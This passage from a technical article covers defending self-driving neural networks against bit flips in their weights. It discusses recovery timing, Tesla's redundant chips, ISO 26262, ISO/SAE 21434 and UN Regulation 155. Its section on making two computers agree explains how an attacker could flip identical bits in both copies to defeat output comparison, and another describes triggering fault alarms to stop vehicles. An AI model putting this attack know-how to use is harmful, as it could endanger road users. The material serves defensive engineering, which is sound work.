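The time budget also limits how long the system can wait between checks. With the second computer, everything except this wait takes 400 of the 690 milliseconds available, which leaves 290. Reading 760 MB of weights every 290 milliseconds takes 2.6 GB per second, about 4% of the peak memory bandwidth that WikiChip's *FSD Chip* lists for Tesla's 2019 driving chip. Checking every frame would take about 22%, unless the check used weights the processor was already fetching.

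A system that checks each result before using it, as Slalom does, never sends a wrong steering command. It must produce a checked result within the time the car can safely drive without a new plan.

### SOTER's recovery takes too long

Shen and colleagues propose that SOTER abort the inference when a fingerprint fails and repeat its preparation phase, which draws new secret coins and rescales the weights for the GPU. Starting the enclave alone takes 1.84 to 2.92 seconds. A car at 30 m/s would travel 55 to 88 metres in that time. STAFI's steer-right faults caused a hazard in 1.32 seconds, half a second less than the fastest start-up.

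Zhao and colleagues measured the 1.32 seconds with openpilot in a driving simulator, while Shen and colleagues timed the enclave on a server that wasn't controlling a vehicle. The two figures suggest that SOTER's remedy is too slow for a steering fault, but only a test of both systems on the same vehicle computer could confirm it.

A designer could keep the enclave running and repeat only the later steps. These include using the slow CPU to compute ten test pairs for every GPU operator, and Shen and colleagues don't report how long that takes. The full preparation starts by contacting the model provider's server for a decryption key, which might be impossible in a tunnel.

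SOTER already uses spare CPU time to prepare newly scaled operators so that it can replace old ones without stopping. A designer could keep a complete set ready to swap in after an alarm. This would use more memory, and an attacker who still controlled the operating system could tamper with the new set too.

### Keeping the vehicle moving

The quickest response is to discard the suspect output and follow the last plan that passed its checks. Each discarded frame leaves the car without a new plan for 50 milliseconds, or 1.5 metres at 30 m/s. Discarding the output works for a flipped activation, provided the software also discards any features it saved from the bad frame. A flipped weight persists across frames, so the software should count discarded frames and switch to another response after two or three in a row.

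Reloading the weights removes the bit flip if the stored copy is intact. The system should verify the manufacturer's signature on the copy, then check the weights again once they are in memory. It doesn't have to reload all 760 MB if keyed checksums show which part is damaged. At 1 GB per second, replacing a 4 MB piece takes about 4 milliseconds.

If Rowhammer flipped a bit in a weight, that bit was stored in a weak memory cell. Restoring the correct value in the same cell lets the attacker flip it again, so the software should move that part of the model elsewhere in memory. Moving it does not stop an attacker with root access, who can overwrite it at any location.

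Rerunning the computation can correct a brief fault, but it typically takes another 42 milliseconds, and the software has to reload any damaged weight first.

A simpler controller could drive while the main network recovers. It might follow the last good path, brake gently and use radar to keep its distance from the vehicle ahead. This controller could be small enough to run entirely in an enclave. But the path soon becomes outdated, since the car travels 60 metres in two seconds and another vehicle may have cut in. The controller also must not rely on the damaged network's estimate of the vehicle ahead.

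### Handing over or stopping

openpilot has a human supervisor, who may be able to correct the steering. In the steer-right runs that ended in a collision, it came after 2.93 seconds on average. A driver who is watching the road with both hands on the wheel might prevent it, but a driver looking at a phone probably wouldn't.

The memory check should also trigger the driver's alarm directly, so that the warning doesn't depend on the damaged network. Zhao and colleagues point out that bit flips can weaken a vehicle's safety mechanisms and cause late or missing hazard warnings. If a flipped bit in a weight makes the network overestimate the distance to the car ahead, a collision warning based on that estimate will come too late.

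Stopping the vehicle is the slowest response. From 30 m/s, hard braking at 8 m/s² takes 3.75 seconds and 56 metres, while gentle braking at 3 m/s² takes 10 seconds and 150 metres. The car has to keep steering throughout, so it still needs a reliable path. Stopping in a motorway lane risks a collision from behind. Reaching the hard shoulder takes longer, and the car must still be able to detect traffic. A delivery robot moving at walking pace can usually stop immediately, unless it is crossing a road.

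### Tesla's two driving chips

Tesla's 2019 driving computer, Hardware 3, is a well-documented example of a system with a second computer. In their Hot Chips conference presentation, Bannon, Venkataramanan and colleagues list two redundant chips, redundant power supplies and cameras with overlapping views. According to WikiChip, each chip has its own memory, storage and operating system. Each power supply feeds half of the cameras, but both chips receive all the video.

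Each chip computes its own plan for the car. A small safety processor compares the plans, and the car acts only if they agree. The safety processor has two cores in lockstep, executing the same instructions while hardware compares their outputs. Lockstep works well for simple processors. Complex ones behave less predictably, as Arm's *comparing lock step redundant execution versus split lock technologies* explains, so designers often run a program twice and compare only the final outputs.

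Comparing the two chips' plans can catch a flipped weight, a wrong activation or a faulty instruction in one chip if the error changes that chip's plan enough, but it doesn't show which chip is wrong. A checksum over each chip's weights could identify the faulty chip when a stored weight has changed, and a third computer could outvote the faulty one.

*Hot Chips 31 Live Blogs* (Cutress, 2019) reports that when Tesla was asked at the 2019 presentation what happens when the chips disagree, it answered that the frame rate is high and a dropped frame doesn't affect performance. Dropping a frame is a reasonable response to a brief fault, but a flipped bit in a weight could make the plans disagree on every frame, and the car would then need another response.

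According to WikiChip, the network program stays in memory for as long as the chip has power, so a flipped bit there could last for a whole drive. The chip supports ECC, and Tesla's compiler generates a CRC checksum for the program, but WikiChip's description doesn't show whether the chip repeats that check during a drive. The chip runs only code that Tesla has signed, but a signature check when the software loads would not detect a bit that flips later.

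Two chips provide this protection only if both run the whole driving system. Cutress reports that Tesla's software developers could divide the work between them instead. For the later AI4 computer (HW4), TeslaMagz's *Tesla AI4 brings two parallel brains to self-driving and Optimus* describes two chips that run the same tasks, check each other and can take over if the other fails. A buyer would need to confirm that the software version in use runs the chips this way.

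### How an attacker can make two computers agree

Comparing the two computers' outputs doesn't reveal a fault when both make the same error. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), the vocabulary of ISO 26262, calls this a common mode failure. One of its examples is a system that compares two temperature sensors and reports a fault if they differ by 5 °C or more. If both sensors fail but their readings differ by less than 5 °C, the system reports no fault.

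Accidental bit flips are very unlikely to cause the same error in two copies of a network. If one random bit flips in each copy of the openpilot-like network, the chance that it is the same bit is about 1 in 6 billion. But an attacker can target the same damaging bits in both copies. Because both computers have the same weights and receive the same camera frames, they would then compute the same wrong path, and comparing their outputs would not reveal the error.

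Causing the same bit flips on both computers is hard with Rowhammer because weak cells are in different places on different memory chips. The attacker needs to run a program on both computers and get the right weights stored in weak cells on each. Different flips might also work if the resulting paths are close enough to pass the comparison. The attack is much easier with root access. If both computers run the same operating system, one vulnerability may give access to both, and the attacker can then write identical changes to each set of weights.

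Using two different networks would make this harder, since bit flips that steer one network to the right would probably have a different effect on the other. But their plans would also differ more in normal driving, so the designer would have to allow a larger difference before raising an alarm. That gives an attacker more room to introduce small errors undetected. Keyed checksums would also help because they can detect changed weights even when both plans agree. Each computer should have its own key, so that a leaked key exposes only one of them.

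### Using alarms to stop the vehicle

An attacker who can't steer the car may still be able to stop it by triggering its fault detector. For example, flipping the lowest bit of a weight has almost no effect on the planned path, but a message authentication code over the weights will detect it. If the car brakes every time a fault is detected, a detector that catches more faults makes this attack easier. Stopping many cars at once could also block roads.

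Ignoring small changes isn't a good solution, because an attacker could combine many of them. The vehicle can instead repair what it can and respond more strongly if the problem continues:

1. After the first failed check, discard the output and reload the damaged piece in a different part of memory. Suspend entertainment apps and other programs that the vehicle doesn't need for driving, since one of them may be the attacker's.
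2. If checks keep failing, switch to the second computer, reduce speed and warn the driver if there is one.
3. If the second computer also fails its checks, use the simpler controller to stop in the safest place the vehicle can reach.

The vehicle should record every alarm, even after a successful repair, so that the manufacturer can recognise an attack on several vehicles. The manufacturer should use closed-loop tests to set how many repairs the vehicle allows before slowing down. An attacker can easily stop the car if this limit is too low, but a limit that is too high lets a dangerous fault continue.

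These steps can't guarantee that the vehicle keeps moving. Some hardware shuts down after a memory error, as the workstation cards in the GPUThor experiments did. An attacker with root access can also stop the driving software directly. The second computer and the simpler controller therefore need their own memory and power, and the attacker's programs must not be able to run on them.

### What the standards require

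ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by accidental faults in road vehicles' electrical and electronic systems, whether from systematic failures, such as design mistakes, or random hardware failures. Its four safety levels, from A to D, determine how strict the requirements are, with D the strictest. The standard covers a weight flipped by cosmic radiation but not one flipped by an attacker, because a random failure rate can't describe a deliberate choice. The 2018 edition added references to cybersecurity, and the next edition of the standard's vocabulary was still a working draft in March 2026.

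ISO's newer *Road vehicles* (2024), or ISO/PAS 8800, covers AI more directly. It addresses unsafe behaviour caused by inadequate outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors in a vehicle's AI, but doesn't list deliberate attacks among these causes. ISO notes that the document doesn't cover specific methods, such as deep neural networks, in detail.

ISO/SAE 21434, published as *Road vehicles* (2021), deals with attacks by setting requirements for managing cybersecurity risk from the first concept to the end of a vehicle's life. The manufacturer identifies assets, meaning things of value, and the properties that need protection, such as integrity. It then works out how an attacker could compromise them, how feasible the attack is and how much harm it could do. Network weights fit the definition of an asset, although the standard's scope and definitions don't mention them. The standard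 doesn't prescribe any particular technology, so a manufacturer can follow it without using an enclave or keyed checksums.

ISO/SAE 21434 is voluntary, but a manufacturer must meet UN Regulation 155 to get a vehicle type approved in countries that apply it. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) requires the manufacturer to assess the risks, protect the vehicle against them and test the protection before approval. The vehicle must be able to detect and prevent attacks and provide data for investigating them. At least once a year, the manufacturer must also report to the approval authority on new attacks and whether its protections still work.

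The regulation's list of threats includes an ordinary user gaining root access, corrupted apps, manipulated data or code, physical tampering, and falsified settings for key functions such as the brakes. Neural-network weights aren't on the list, but the manufacturer must also consider "any other relevant risk", so it can't leave out bit flips in weights merely because they aren't listed.

UNECE lists access control as the protection against falsified settings, but this doesn't stop Rowhammer, which bypasses access rights. When a listed protection is insufficient, the regulation requires another appropriate one. It also covers denial of service, including attacks that flood a control unit with messages to provoke faults, and requires measures to detect such attacks and recover from them. This is a good reason to test for false alarms as well as missed faults.

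ISO 26262 covers accidental corruption of network weights. ISO/SAE 21434 and UN Regulation 155 cover deliberate corruption through their general duties, but none of these documents names it specifically. A manufacturer with separate safety and security teams should make one of them responsible for such attacks. All of these rules apply to road vehicles, so they may not bind the maker of a pavement robot, who could still adopt them voluntarily.

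For the openpilot-like car, the risk assessment could include an entry like this one, which adds the time limit from the safety analysis to the terms of ISO/SAE 21434:

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Asset | Weights, biases and normalisation parameters in memory |
| Property to protect | Integrity |
| Threat | An app flips chosen bits with Rowhammer, or gains root access and overwrites them |
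| Possible damage | The car leaves its lane or hits the vehicle ahead |
| Time limit | 0.69 seconds at 30 m/s, until closed-loop tests provide a measured minimum |
| Response | Repair and continue, then switch computers, then stop |
| Evidence | Tests with the worst flips found, and tests in which an attacker repeatedly triggers alarms |
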